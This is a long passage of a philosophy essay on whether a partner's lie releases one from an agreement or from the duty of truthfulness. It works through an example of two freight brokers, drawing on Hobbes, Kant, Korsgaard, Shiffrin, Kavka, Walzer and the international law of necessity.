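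Suppose the brokers' agreement also included a duty of this kind, requiring each firm to warn the other about dangerous roads. Birch's lie about its trucks would not entitle Alder to stay silent about an icy mountain pass, because the danger would fall on Birch's drivers, who had nothing to do with the lie.

### Hobbes and Machiavelli on keeping faith

Thomas Hobbes used "covenant" to mean a contract in which one or both parties must perform later. In *Leviathan* (1651), he says that if neither party has performed and no court or government can enforce the covenant, "any reasonable suspicion" makes it void.

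Hobbes argues that words alone are too weak to restrain people's ambition, greed and anger. Unless the parties fear a power that can force them to perform, the one that goes first has no assurance that the other will follow, and may be putting itself in an enemy's power. Hobbes thinks that nobody can give up the right to defend his life and means of living, so nobody has to take that risk. But where a government can enforce covenants, it is no longer reasonable to fear that the other party won't perform, and whoever agreed to perform first must do so.

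Hobbes also requires the suspicion to come from something that happened after the parties made their covenant. Alder knew from the start that Birch was a competitor with a motive to lie. Since this knowledge did not stop Alder from making the agreement, it cannot excuse Alder from keeping it. Birch's false figure is the kind of new fact Hobbes has in mind.

This rule makes it fairly easy for a covenant to lapse, but Hobbes does not think it reasonable for people to break their word whenever it benefits them. He attributes that view to a character he calls the Foole. His reply concerns cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make it perform.

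He answers in part that someone who breaks a covenant may happen to gain, but an action that could be expected to lead to ruin was not reasonable just because it turned out well. He adds that in a state of war nobody can survive without allies. A person who breaks covenants and thinks it reasonable to do so can join a group only if its members misjudge him, and he cannot reasonably count on that.

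Birch resembles Hobbes's Foole because it benefited from Alder's honest reports and then broke its word. Alder would not resemble the Foole if it merely stopped sending figures, because Hobbes does not ask people to keep their side of an agreement without protection when the other party has shown it will not keep its own. Alder would resemble the Foole if Birch repaid Alder's losses and sent a true figure, and Alder still lied to it.

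Hobbes helps Alder only up to a point. Two brokers in a country with working courts are not in a state of war, and a lost load does not threaten anyone's life. If a court or an arbitrator could make Birch pay damages for its lie, Hobbes would probably say the agreement still stood.

Niccolò Machiavelli's advice in chapter 18 of *The Prince* (1532) is much more permissive. He says that a prudent ruler should not keep his word when doing so would harm him and the reasons for giving it no longer exist. He concedes that this would be bad advice if all people were good, but argues that because people are bad and would not keep their word to the ruler, he need not keep his word to them.

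Hobbes and Machiavelli both treat the faithlessness of others as a reason for not keeping one's word, but they need different premises. For Hobbes, there must be a reasonable suspicion about the particular partner that arises after the covenant is made, and no power to enforce the covenant. He also needs the claim that nobody can be obliged to keep a covenant at the risk of his own destruction. Machiavelli must assume that people in general are faithless, and that this can release a ruler from a promise to someone who has not yet broken faith with him.

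Machiavelli's argument therefore justifies more than Alder wants it to. Alder wants to say that Birch's breach made a difference, but if the general faithlessness of brokers were enough justification, Birch could have used the same argument to defend its original lie.

Machiavelli also tells the ruler to hide his faithlessness skilfully. His example is Pope Alexander VI, who, he says, did nothing but deceive people and always found someone to believe him. This requires another assumption, that enough people remain trusting. It is hard to see why they would if faithlessness were as common and well known as Machiavelli suggests. He answers that people are simple and preoccupied with their immediate needs.

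### Suspending openly and pretending to perform

Suppose Birch's breach does release Alder, at least for now, from having to send a true figure. Alder could use that release by writing to Birch before next Monday: "You told us you had four trucks free when you had more. We will not send any more figures until you have explained this and paid for the loads we turned away."

Sending a false figure is different, because it can mislead Birch only if Birch thinks Alder is still keeping the agreement. Alder would be claiming to be free of the agreement while relying on Birch's belief that it was still in force.

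Alder might reply that a false figure no longer breaks a promise once the agreement is suspended. That could be true if the suspension took effect as soon as Birch lied. If Alder must first give notice, as a state normally must, it would be breaking its promise as well as lying. But even an immediate suspension would only return the brokers to where they were before the agreement, when Alder would also have needed a justification for lying to Birch.

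The treaty rules support this distinction. The Vienna Convention releases states from performing a treaty while it is suspended, but bars them from doing anything that would tend to obstruct its resumption. If Alder secretly lied and Birch found out, the brokers would find it harder to trust each other's figures again. Pretending the agreement still held could also weaken Alder's claim to have been released from it. The International Law Commission noted that a state may, through inaction, lose the right to invoke a ground for ending a treaty. A state that knew about a breach and carried on as though the treaty still applied might find it hard to argue later that the breach had freed it.

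Hobbes's rule about covenants has the same limit. If a covenant is void, nobody has to perform it, but that doesn't entitle anyone to pretend to perform it. Hobbes does call force and fraud the two cardinal virtues in war, but he bases this on his view that nothing is unjust where there is no common power. To use that argument, Alder would have to show that there was no common power over it and Birch, and one false figure isn't enough to show that.

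Pretending may not even benefit Alder. With the earlier payoffs, where stopping the exchange is worth 2 to Alder, pretending is better for Alder than open suspension only if Birch has gone back to telling the truth.

Silence is harder to classify. If Alder sends nothing and gives no reason, it has not lied, and Birch will probably realise that something is wrong. But if the brokers usually send no message when their number has not changed, Birch will take the silence as a report of no change, and Alder is deceiving Birch if it intends this. Alder could avoid the problem by sending a short note saying that it has stopped reporting.

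Alder therefore has a good case for suspending the agreement next Monday, as long as it tells Birch. But Birch's breach does not by itself give Alder a case for sending a false figure. Alder would need a separate argument for that, for example that a firm is no longer owed the truth once it has lied.

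## Deciding whether a liar is still owed the truth

Even if Birch's breach ended the brokers' agreement at once, most people would say that any figure Alder sends next Monday should be true. People usually owe each other the truth even if they never agreed to tell it. If a stranger asks the way to the station, it would be wrong to misdirect him for fun, even though he has made no bargain with anyone.

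Whether Birch's lie cancels this duty depends partly on whom Alder owes it to. If Alder owes it only to Birch, Birch might lose its claim to the truth by lying. If Alder also owes truthfulness to itself, or to everyone who relies on what people say, Birch's lie cannot cancel the whole duty, because Birch can lose only its own claim.

### Kant and the murderer

In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained that a "German philosopher" had taken truthfulness to absurd lengths by holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asked whether a friend of ours he was pursuing had taken refuge in our house. Immanuel Kant replied by defending that view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). Philosophers now call the example the murderer at the door, although neither Constant nor Kant mentions a door. It was a stock example that went back at least to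 Augustine. According to *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’* (Timmermann, 2025), Kant had not argued in print for an absolute duty of truthfulness before.

Kant assumes that the householder has to answer yes or no, so he cannot stay silent. Timmermann explains that the murderer is threatening to kill the householder too. Kant concedes that a false answer does not wrong someone who unjustly forces it out of us, but he thinks it wrongs people in general. By lying, the householder does what he can to make people stop believing declarations. This undermines every right that rests on a contract, because contracts depend on declarations. Kant concludes that a lie always injures someone, "if not another individual, yet mankind generally".

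Kant also holds the liar responsible for whatever follows. If the householder says that his friend is out, and the friend has slipped out without his knowledge and meets the murderer in the street, the householder may be legally to blame for the death. If he had told the truth as he knew it, the neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house.

Timmermann calls Kant's argument from contracts "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that the theologian Johann David Michaelis published in 1750. One obvious problem is that a lie to a murderer will hardly make anyone trust contracts less. Kant could answer that he is concerned with the principle the liar adopts, not the effects of one lie. But that principle might be very narrow, such as lying only to murderers who force one to answer. Everyone could know that people act on this principle and still trust each other's contracts.

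The argument is stronger against Alder. If brokers generally took a partner's lie as permission to lie back, any broker receiving a figure would have to wonder whether the sender was lying in return for an old lie. Birch is also not forcing Alder to answer.

Kant discussed a case closer to Alder's in his lectures on ethics in the 1770s, which survive in students' notes. In his example, I tell a swindler that he will hear the truth, though he has no right to it, and then I lie to him. Kant says that because the swindler deceived me first, I have done him no injustice and "he cannot complain". But I am still a liar, because I have acted against the rights of humanity. Kant compares this to a broken peace. If one country's breach entitled the other to break the peace in revenge, no peace would be secure.

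Elsewhere the lectures are more lenient than the essay. Kant says that if an enemy takes me by the throat and asks where I keep my money, a false answer is not a lie, because he knows I will not tell him the truth if I can help it. Kant also allows a lie as a weapon of defence when someone forces a statement from me and means to misuse it, and silence would not put them off. Neither exception covers Alder, because it would be sending its figure as a true report and nobody is forcing it to send one.

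These notes need some caution because, as Mahon (2003) points out in *Kant on Lies, Candour and Reticence*, Kant taught from another philosopher's textbooks and was not necessarily giving his own views. His views also changed. In the 1770s, Timmermann says, Kant thought that lying broke a tacit social contract that lets people exchange information, which left room for some harmless untruths. By the 1790s he thought of truthfulness as an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. This later view helps Alder even less, since nothing Birch does could release Alder from a duty it owes itself.

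### Korsgaard on lying to a deceiver

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that Kant's own principles leave more room for the householder's lie than he realised. She tests the lie against two versions of the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme moral principle, and gets a different answer from each.

The Formula of Universal Law requires people to act only on a maxim they could will to be a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "When I need money, I will borrow it and falsely promise to pay it back." On Korsgaard's interpretation, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. The false promise fails, as most lies do, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone short of money made them.

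She thinks the lie to the murderer is different because he is a deceiver himself. Her argument has four steps:

1. A murderer who expects to find his victim by asking questions has to hide what he is doing.
2. He therefore assumes that the householder does not know she is talking to a murderer.
3. Suppose everyone lied to murderers in this situation, and he knew it. He would still not expect her to lie, because he thinks she takes him for an ordinary visitor.
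4. So he would believe her. The lie works even if everyone tells it, and the maxim passes.

Korsgaard says the murderer has put himself in "a morally unprotected position" by deceiving the householder. She admits the maxim evades the test more than it passes it.

The same reasoning seems to cover Alder. Birch thinks its lie has gone unnoticed, so even if every broker lied to partners it had secretly caught lying, Birch would have no reason to expect a false figure. Alder's case differs slightly, because Alder recently asked Birch how many trucks it had, and Birch may be wondering why. More importantly, Korsgaard defends lying to a deceiver as a way to counteract what the deception is meant to achieve. A false figure next Monday cannot bring back the loads that Alder turned away last Monday. It would counteract a deception only if Birch were planning another one.

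Timmermann doubts that permission to lie should depend on the murderer's deceit. In the traditional versions of the story, the pursuer comes openly, sword in hand. If we may lie to a murderer who hides his purpose, why may we not lie to an honest one? Korsgaard answers that the householder should refuse to tell an honest murderer anything, and may lie if he forces her to speak. But then the force, rather than the universal law argument, justifies the lie.

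Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, rejects Korsgaard's third step. He thinks the householder's maxim is "Lie to murderers," not "Lie to people you think are murderers." If everyone followed the first maxim, a murderer would know that people lie to murderers and that he was one, so he would expect a lie and disbelieve it. The maxim would fail after all. "Lie to partners who have lied to you" would fail too, since Birch knows that it lied.

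Pruss argues that a maxim expresses what a person values. Someone who values learning from the wise wants teachers who are wise, and would be glad to be told if she had picked a fool. He also imagines a drug that cures an unpleasant disease but kills people with another disease that doctors easily mistake for it. A doctor who knows that a patient has the first disease is right to prescribe the drug. But if every doctor prescribed it whenever they thought they knew a patient had that disease, many patients would die. Testing a rule based on what doctors think they know would therefore give the wrong verdict on an acceptable act.

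Pruss's view is awkward because people cannot deliberately lie to murderers they have not recognised. He replies that in Kant's test we imagine the maxim as a law of nature, so people in the imagined world lie to every murderer, whatever they believe. Korsgaard's version at least describes something people could do. Still, Alder would be unwise to rely on a test whose result changes when "believe" is added to the maxim.

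Korsgaard raises another difficulty herself. A man comes to your door pretending to conduct a survey. He is really a philanthropist who wants to give money to people who meet certain criteria. You know this, and although you do not qualify, you could get some money by lying. Her argument permits this lie as well, because the philanthropist thinks you have not seen through him.

Korsgaard accepts that she cannot show the lie to the philanthropist to be impermissible, but she sees no moral reason to tell it. The householder who lies to the murderer is helping her friend and refusing to let her honesty serve an evil purpose. Nobody needs help in the philanthropist's case, and Korsgaard thinks the best response is to tell him you know what he is up to. She says this would also be the best response to the murderer if it could work on him. It could well work on Birch, which has customers and a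 reputation to protect.

### Why she thinks the lie is still a wrong

Kant's Formula of Humanity requires people to treat others always as ends and never merely as means. Korsgaard turns this into a test of whether the other person could possibly agree to what you are doing, regardless of whether they would mind.

Suppose you ask a friend for a loan and promise to repay it next week, knowing that you won't. If she believes you, she cannot agree to a false promise, because she does not know that it is false. If she sees through you and hands over the money anyway, she either tells you to forget the promise and makes the money a gift, or only pretends to accept the promise. In neither case has she accepted a false promise. Every lie fails this test of whether the other person could agree to it, because it only deceives someone who does not know that it is a lie.

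Although Birch was dishonest, it could not agree to receive a false figure any more than an honest firm could. The formula protects people's capacity to reason and choose, and the people who run Birch still have that capacity, even if they have used it badly. Korsgaard points out that, for Kant, a person cannot forfeit the respect due to him as someone who reasons.

But she thinks the same formula can explain why people may resist a liar. A liar tries to use someone else's honesty as a tool, and nobody has to submit to that, so lying to a liar can be a form of self-defence, like meeting force with force.

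To reconcile these ideas, Korsgaard borrows a distinction from the political philosopher John Rawls, who separated the principles of a perfectly just society from those for dealing with injustice. She treats the Formula of Humanity as an ideal to live up to in everyday dealings. Where living up to it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards and a guide to the least objectionable response. The Formula of Universal Law sets a limit that nobody may cross even then. Korsgaard compares this to Kant's rules of war, which let a nation defend itself but keep peace as the long-term aim.

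This explains why someone might reasonably regret even a justified lie. It also avoids a rule that people may lie whenever honesty would have very bad results, which leaves unclear how bad the results must be. But Korsgaard does not work out which parts of the ideal take priority, so applying it depends heavily on judgment. And if Pruss is right about the maxim, lying to the murderer also crosses the limit, and her theory loses its main example.

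Alder could accept the whole theory and still have trouble using it. Sending true figures to a firm that returns false ones might well make Alder a tool of Birch's dishonesty, but Alder can stop sending them. Korsgaard even thinks it would be cleaner to kick the murderer off the porch than to lie to him, as long as this did not seriously hurt him, and refusing to give Birch a figure is much milder than that.

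### Whether a liar loses a right to the truth

Constant's own solution to the murderer's question was to tie the duty to tell the truth to the hearer's rights. He argued that every duty corresponds to somebody's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius had put a similar idea into his definition of a lie in 1625. In his strict sense, a false statement is a lie only if it violates a right the hearer still has, and he describes that right as a freedom to judge. He used this definition partly to work out what people at war may tell their enemies.

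Timmermann notes that early modern writers distinguished lies from morally innocent falsehoods, and that Kant accepted the distinction in his early lectures but later rejected it. Some of the disagreement was about words. *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers* (MacIntyre, 1994) describes a tradition in which some writers forbade all lying but did not count an untruth told for a just reason as a lie, while others said that some lying is permissible. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century cardinal, counted John Milton among this tradition's modern followers. He stressed that they all thought a just reason was "extreme, rare, great, or at least special", so a broker's anger about a bad week would hardly count.

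Kant objected that truth is not a possession that can belong to one person and not another. This is not a strong reply, because Constant could speak instead of a right not to be lied to, which does not require anyone to own a truth. Kant's main objection is that the duty of truthfulness is the same toward everyone. Constant denied this, so Kant needs his argument about contracts to support it.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found ordinary moral opinion undecided on whether truthfulness is a duty that needs no further justification or rests on a general right to hear the truth, which people can forfeit or circumstances can suspend. He thought it would be strange if people could kill but not lie to defend their rights.

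The easiest cases for the rights view are questions that nobody has a right to ask. Suppose Birch asks whether Alder's owner has cancer. She does, and "That's private" would give the answer away. Many people would find a false "No" acceptable. Birch never had a right to know this, and neither would an honest firm, so Birch's lie about its trucks is irrelevant. If Alder wants to use that lie to justify giving a false figure, it needs to show that Birch had a right to a true one and lost it by lying.

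If Birch did lose it, someone has to say how much it lost and for how long.

| What Birch loses by lying | What Alder could then do | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any right to the truth, for good | Tell Birch ten years later that an unsafe bridge is safe | Nearly everyone has lied to someone, so hardly anyone would have a right to the truth. |
| The right to the truth about trucks, until it makes amends | Send a false figure next Monday | Birch is unlikely to make amends while it thinks nobody has noticed its lie. |
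| The right to the truth about trucks, while its deception can still do harm | Send a false figure if this would prevent the harm | Self-defence now justifies the lie, and the lost right adds little. |

Alder probably has the middle version in mind. Most people would agree that trust should return after an apology and repayment. But if Alder tells Birch what it must make up for, Birch will stop believing Alder's figures, so a false one will be useless. If Alder says nothing, it alone secretly decides how long Birch goes without the truth.

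It also matters who may lie to Birch. If only Alder may, then Cedar, the third broker, must still tell Birch the truth. That seems right, but it means that Birch has lost a claim against one firm rather than a general right. If everybody may lie to Birch, one false figure about trucks has exposed it to deception by people it never wronged. Birch could also claim that Alder's lie forfeited Alder's own right to the truth, since Birch may not know why Alder lied or may insist that Birch was honest all along.

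Forfeiture is attractive partly because it seems fair. Sissela Bok observes in *Lying* (1978) that liars want to be free riders, lying to others without being lied to. Birch wanted the same when it relied on Alder's true number while hiding its own. Alder could end the free ride by giving a false figure, but it could also do so by giving no figure at all.

Bok also thinks there is a presumption against lying, so a lie needs special considerations in its favour. Showing that Birch has lost its right to the truth would remove one objection to Alder's lie, but Alder would still have to give a reason for telling it.

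### Self-defence and the rules of business

Alder might give as its reason that everybody in the freight business bluffs. Sherwood (2021) argues against this sort of exemption in *A Lie Is a Lie*. In his example, a salesman named Zach has had no enquiries about a new packaging machine, and his boss wants it sold at almost any price. Zach tells a customer that several others are interested and that his boss will not allow a discount. They settle on 20% off. Sherwood thinks that Zach's lie is as wrong as a lie anywhere else, and that any lie is wrong unless something weightier justifies it.

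Many people act as though they disagree. In one simulation that Sherwood cites, 96 business students represented a manufacturer that knew a part would be obsolete within three years. When the supplier asked directly how long the contract was likely to last, 55% lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told the truth.

One defence of such lies is that negotiators tacitly agree to them, as poker players agree to bluffing. Sherwood asks what would happen if negotiators made this agreement explicit. Zach would have to tell his customer that there was considerable interest in the machine and add that this might not be true. The customer would learn nothing, and Zach would have no reason to say it. Liars want to be believed, which they could not expect if everyone had agreed to ignore the truth. Sherwood adds that people who expect lies have not consented to them, just as someone who has to walk through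 a dangerous neighbourhood has not consented to a mugging. Negotiations also affect people who take no part in them. He makes a partial exception for places like tourist bazaars, where the purchases are inessential and everyone expects lies.

The defence does not help Alder in any case, because Alder would not be following a known rule. The brokers had agreed to tell the truth, and Alder is counting on Birch to believe its figure.

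Self-defence is a better argument. Thomas Carson holds that a negotiator may lie about his position if the other side is clearly lying about its own and the lie is likely to harm him, provided some further conditions are met. Sherwood answers that these first two conditions almost never hold together. If Alder believes Birch's false figure, it does not know that Birch is lying. Once Alder knows, it will not believe the figure, so the figure cannot harm it. Sherwood says the conditions produce a "nil set", meaning that no case meets them.

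Carson replies that even a lie that is seen through can create doubt or provoke a revealing reaction, but he concedes that his principle seldom justifies lying. Sherwood himself suggests that a negotiator who knows that the other side has lied, but not which statement was false, could still be harmed, though he thinks such cases are marginal. He also doubts that lying back would help, because it does not undo the first lie the way a raised arm stops a blow.

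Sherwood's argument is good, but it leaves out a harm that matters to the brokers. If Alder keeps sending true figures, Birch can use them to set its prices while Alder has to guess at Birch's. Alder is at this disadvantage even if it disbelieves everything Birch says, and sending a false figure would reduce the disadvantage. So a known liar can sometimes still do harm that a lie would protect against, though in most such cases keeping quiet would protect against it too.

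Gregory Dees and Peter Cramton hold that the duty to negotiate honestly weakens or disappears when the parties have no basis for trusting each other. Under this principle, Alder would not need proof that Birch was lying again. Sherwood objects that it allows people to lie first to anyone they have no reason to trust. The philosopher Alan Strudler objects too, saying that it seems to let a negotiator do anything to an opponent. Like Machiavelli's argument, the principle might have justified Birch's original lie.

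Sherwood is also unpersuaded that a liar's disrespect frees others from their duty to be honest. He thinks reciprocity suits favours, so if you stop doing me favours, I can stop doing them for you. But he regards lying as a harm, not a withheld favour, and nobody thinks a murder gives other people a right to murder in return. The comparison with murder may not be enough to make his case, because people do lose some protections by doing wrong. A thief can lose his liberty, for instance, though a court normally decides that, and does so openly.

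Joseph Heath, whom Sherwood discusses, thinks a firm may still have an excuse for a bad practice that its competitors have all adopted if refusing to join in would cost it an unreasonable amount and it does something to end the practice. Alder would not meet the second condition by secretly sending a false figure.

### Shiffrin on keeping trust possible

Seana Shiffrin argues in *Speech Matters* (2014) that a lie can be wrong even if nobody believes it. She says people need reliable ways of telling each other what they think, because otherwise they could not understand one another or meet their moral duties. In her view, liars act on a principle that, if everyone knew about it, would make it irrational to trust what people say. She does not claim that most lies actually reduce trust, and she thinks a lie that is never discovered is wrong for the same reason as one that is.

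She allows that some situations suspend the presumption of truthfulness. Scanlon (2017) quotes her explanation that the murderer aims to use the information to commit a crime. Telling him where her friend is would make the householder complicit, so she may say something false about it, whether or not the murderer has lied or lost any right.

It also does not entitle her to lie to him about everything. As Simpson's review of *Speech Matters* explains, Shiffrin thinks the householder may not invent an elaborate story or pretend to be the murderer's ally while working against him. On this view, Alder would have to ask whether giving Birch a true figure would make it complicit in wrongdoing. It might if Birch meant to use the figure to cheat a shipper, but it would not if Birch only wants to decide what to charge.

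Several critics have asked Shiffrin why a murderer who lies to us should not lose his claim to honesty. Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, replies that truthfulness is not a resource to withhold from people who fail to cooperate. She thinks lying to wrongdoers because of their wrongs partly cuts them off from moral relations with others. She argues that people deserve respect because they are capable of acting morally, even if they don't do so reliably. Most wrongdoers also need help from people they can trust to be able to change.

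Suppose Birch asks Alder, "If we pay for the loads you lost, will you deal with us again?" A false answer would hinder Birch's attempt to put things right. Shiffrin doubts that anyone can forfeit a right to the truth on questions like this. A false truck figure is less serious, but if Birch later discovered it, he would have less reason to believe Alder's answer about making amends.

Simpson thinks Shiffrin exaggerates how fragile trust is. She believes people can restore good relations with someone who has been violent, so surely, he argues, they can also do so with someone who has deceived them. He suggests that her arguments give us reasons not to trick murderers and muggers, but that an emergency can override those reasons. This seems right, and it would make her view easier to accept in the murderer's case. It would not help Alder unless Alder faced an emergency, because a reason that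 can be overridden still counts when nothing overrides it.

### From "Birch cannot complain" to "Alder may lie"

"Birch cannot complain" can mean two things. It may mean that Birch has lost its standing to object, like Jeff, the cheat who reproached Kate for cheating, even though Alder would still wrong Birch by lying. Or it may mean that Birch has lost the right that a lie would violate, so that Alder's lie would not wrong Birch but could wrong somebody else. Kant's remarks about the swindler show that a person can accept this second claim and still think that the lie is wrong.

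Constant's and Grotius's views can close the gap, because they hold that a false statement is wrong, or is a lie at all, only when it violates somebody's right. If Birch has lost its right to a true figure, and nobody else has a right to one, Alder may send a false figure. Both conditions need checking. A shipper might ask Birch how many trucks are available in the area, and Birch might pass on Alder's number in good faith. The shipper has not lied to anyone, so it has not forfeited any right to a true figure.

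Korsgaard can justify a lie to Birch without saying that Birch has lost its right to the truth. She relies on Birch's mistaken belief that nobody has caught it, and on Alder's right to resist being used. Those grounds might permit Alder to give a false figure if Birch were about to deceive it again, though she would prefer Alder to tell Birch what it knows. Carson's principle similarly allows the lie because it protects Alder from a deception that is still going on. Dees and Cramton's principle would also permit it, but only by making honesty depend on trust to a degree that few people would accept. Sherwood rejects all these justifications in ordinary business dealings, and Shiffrin does not think that Birch lost its right to the truth by lying.

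Alder's best argument is that it needs protection from something Birch is still doing. But Alder has not yet named any serious harm that giving a false figure would prevent and staying silent would not.

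## Testing a claim of urgency

Alder could name such a harm by saying it needs the false figure to survive the week. This defence differs from "Birch lied first" because Alder might face an emergency while its partner is honest, and a partner's lie might do no serious damage.

| | Alder faces a serious, imminent loss | Alder faces no such loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Birch lied first** | Birch's lie has left Alder short of cash, and Alder will fail on Friday unless Birch believes a false figure. | Alder wants to send a false figure because Birch sent one. |
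| **Birch has been honest** | A violent man is looking for one of Alder's drivers and gets the Monday figures from a clerk at Birch. | Alder wants a better price for its loads. |

Few people would defend a lie told only to get a better price, but most would let Alder hide its driver. Urgency can therefore justify deceiving an innocent party.

If so, Alder may not need Birch's earlier lie to justify its own in an emergency. The earlier lie mainly affects who can fairly be made to bear the cost. Suppose an honest figure would cost Alder $50,000, and a false one would cost Birch $60,000 instead. If Birch has been honest, Alder would save itself by pushing a larger loss onto a firm that didn't cause the trouble. If Birch's lie caused the trouble, Alder can more easily argue that Birch should pay for it. But if the $60,000 would come from Cedar, the honest third broker, Birch's lie makes no difference.

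### Kavka on defensive violations

Kavka argues that an act that is normally wrong can be permissible when others are doing it too. He borrows an example from a novel, in which two distrustful rivals are stuck in a lift, each pointing a loaded gun at the other. Each is permitted to keep aiming as long as the other does. Both may have done nothing wrong beforehand, because each might have heard from a usually reliable source that the other was armed and meant to kill him.

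Kavka's explanation starts from the idea that much of morality is a system of restraints that benefits everyone. People give up lying and stealing, and in return they are safer from the lies and thefts of others. Someone who breaks the rules while others keep them gets this protection without giving anything up. Kavka calls a violation offensive if its aim is to gain an advantage over people who are complying, and defensive if its aim is to avoid the disadvantage of complying when others do not. He thinks offensive violations are wrong, but defensive ones are often permissible, especially when vital interests are at stake.

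Kavka's main business example is a manufacturer who has contracted to sell widgets to an honest foreign government. An election or coup then brings in officials who demand bribes. Foreign competitors regularly pay such bribes and would gladly take over the deal. The manufacturer cannot stop these competitors, his own country has no law against foreign bribery, and backing out would do nothing to discourage corruption. His life's work and that of many loyal employees depend on the sale. Kavka thinks it is permissible for the manufacturer to pay the bribes in these circumstances.

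A. Carl Kotchian, president of the aircraft company Lockheed, made a similar argument after the company bribed high Japanese officials to help sell its TriStar planes to a Japanese airline. He said that American law did not forbid the payments at the time, and that Lockheed had to follow the system if it wanted a chance. Kavka also cites an American executive's account of corporate tax in Italy, where companies understated their profits by 30% to 70% and the authorities treated the reported figure as an opening bid. An American bank's Italian subsidiary paid more than its fair share because its manager refused to understate its profits. Kavka admires the manager but does not think morality required his honesty.

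The tax case is less useful to Alder than it looks. Italian officials expected companies to understate their profits, so the false returns probably deceived nobody about their profits, whereas Birch would believe Alder's figure.

Kavka sets four conditions for a defensive violation by a business to be permissible, the first two of which he takes from Hobbes:

1. No effective authority enforces the rule. What matters is what the law prevents in practice, whatever it formally forbids.
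2. The firm is vulnerable to its competitors' violations. A company that dominates its market cannot plausibly say it must break the rules to survive.
3. The vital interests of its owners or employees depend on the firm. Kavka thinks a company has no significant right to survive apart from the interests of these people.
4. The interests at stake outweigh both the harm to innocent bystanders and rule-keepers and the unfairness to the rule-keepers.

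The last condition can change the verdict in his own examples. If the lift is full of children, it is no longer clear that the rivals may keep their guns up. If refusing to pay a bribe would lead to an investigation that removed corrupt officials, the widget maker's justification for paying is doubtful too. Kavka points out that some Japanese officials did lose their posts after Lockheed's bribes became public. Lockheed might have achieved the same result by refusing to pay and announcing early that the officials had asked for bribes.

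A firm that bribes because others do gains an advantage over competitors that still refuse and free-rides on their restraint, which gives those competitors a special complaint. Cedar would have this complaint if it kept reporting its trucks honestly while Alder and Birch both lied. Even if Alder lied only to catch up with Birch, it would also get ahead of Cedar. Kavka counts the risk that others will imitate the violation as part of the harm.

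Kavka admits that the fourth condition does not specify how much weight each consideration deserves, which he leaves to a wider theory of ethics. The condition can still help in unclear cases. In his example, Company X is considering deceptive advertising for a dangerous product to protect itself from an unscrupulous competitor. The company might survive without the advertising, its owners and employees might get by if it failed, and a lawsuit might restrain the competitor. The advertising would hurt consumers and an honest rival, perhaps as much as it would help Company X. Kavka thinks these doubts together make the deception wrong, even though none would settle the matter alone.

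Kavka's conditions do not require an emergency, though. Italian companies could understate their profits every year for decades. Apart from the condition that the law be ineffective, none of the conditions requires the firm to have run out of honest options. So Kavka's account may permit a defensive violation that isn't urgent, and Alder needs a stricter test if it wants to rely on urgency.

### Necessity and supreme emergency

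Article 25 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility provides a legal test for claims of urgency. A state may plead necessity only if breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state owed the obligation or of the international community. Unlike countermeasures, the plea does not require the other state to have done anything wrong.

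In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested.

Financial trouble is harder to use as an excuse. The Ottoman Empire said it had paid Russia late because its finances were desperate. In 1912 a tribunal accepted that a state need not destroy itself to meet an obligation, but found that paying about six million francs would not have endangered the empire.

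The political theorist Michael Walzer's test concerns a much worse act than breaking a treaty. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he asks whether anything could justify Britain's decision in late 1940 to bomb German cities. The bombing killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. At the time, bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon, and they could fly effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that managed to attack their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it, so crews could not reasonably aim at anything smaller than a fairly large city.

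Walzer concludes, with some hesitation, that a nation may override the rights of innocent people in a supreme emergency. The danger must be imminent and exceptionally terrible, as a Nazi victory would have been. He thinks leaders who do this still commit a crime and should acknowledge it. British leaders also defended the bombing of German cities as a reprisal for German raids, but he calls that a bad argument and rests his own case on the danger.

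The table compares what the three tests require.

| | Defensive violation | Necessity | Supreme emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Imminence** | Not required | The peril must be near, and the evidence must establish it objectively. | The danger must be near as well as terrible. |
| **Alternatives** | Legal remedies must be ineffective. | There must be no other lawful way, even a costlier one. | There must be no other way to fight and win. |
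| **Self-created danger** | No separate condition | The plea fails if the state contributed substantially to the danger. | No separate condition |

No broker could meet Walzer's test as he states it. He does not extend it to individuals, who he says "can only attack their attackers", even to save their own lives. But giving a false truck figure is a far smaller wrong than bombing a city, so a smaller danger might justify it. Alder can apply his requirements that the danger be near and the alternatives exhausted without showing that it faces anything like a Nazi victory.

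"Imminent" is the hardest of these requirements to apply. In Hungary's dispute with Czechoslovakia over the Danube dams, the International Court of Justice said that even a peril far in the future can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. In the chapter of *Just and Unjust Wars* on striking first, Walzer proposes a test of sufficient threat instead of imminent attack. The enemy must clearly intend harm and be actively preparing to do it, and waiting must greatly increase the risk.

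Walzer applies this to Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. He doubts that Egypt meant to start a war, but he thinks Israel was justified in attacking first because Egypt could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long. This stretches the idea of self-defence a good deal, and one could accept his point about waiting without accepting his verdict on the war. If a bank will close Alder on Friday, but Alder's last chance to prevent it is on Monday, the matter becomes urgent on Monday. Walzer also insists that provocations are not threats. Birch's lie last Monday may infuriate Alder, but it does not show that Alder is in danger next Monday.

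### When an ally may stay out of a war

Rubin (2026), in *High, Dry and Allied*, applies similar ideas to states that break a promise to defend an ally under attack. Rubin holds that a state may sometimes break this promise, but not whenever it likes.

One ground for breaking a promise is survival. Suppose China attacks the United States and credibly threatens to destroy South Korea with nuclear weapons if it helps. South Korea could add little to American defences, and most of its 52 million people could die. Rubin thinks South Korea is permitted to stay out, even though the United States has not wronged it.

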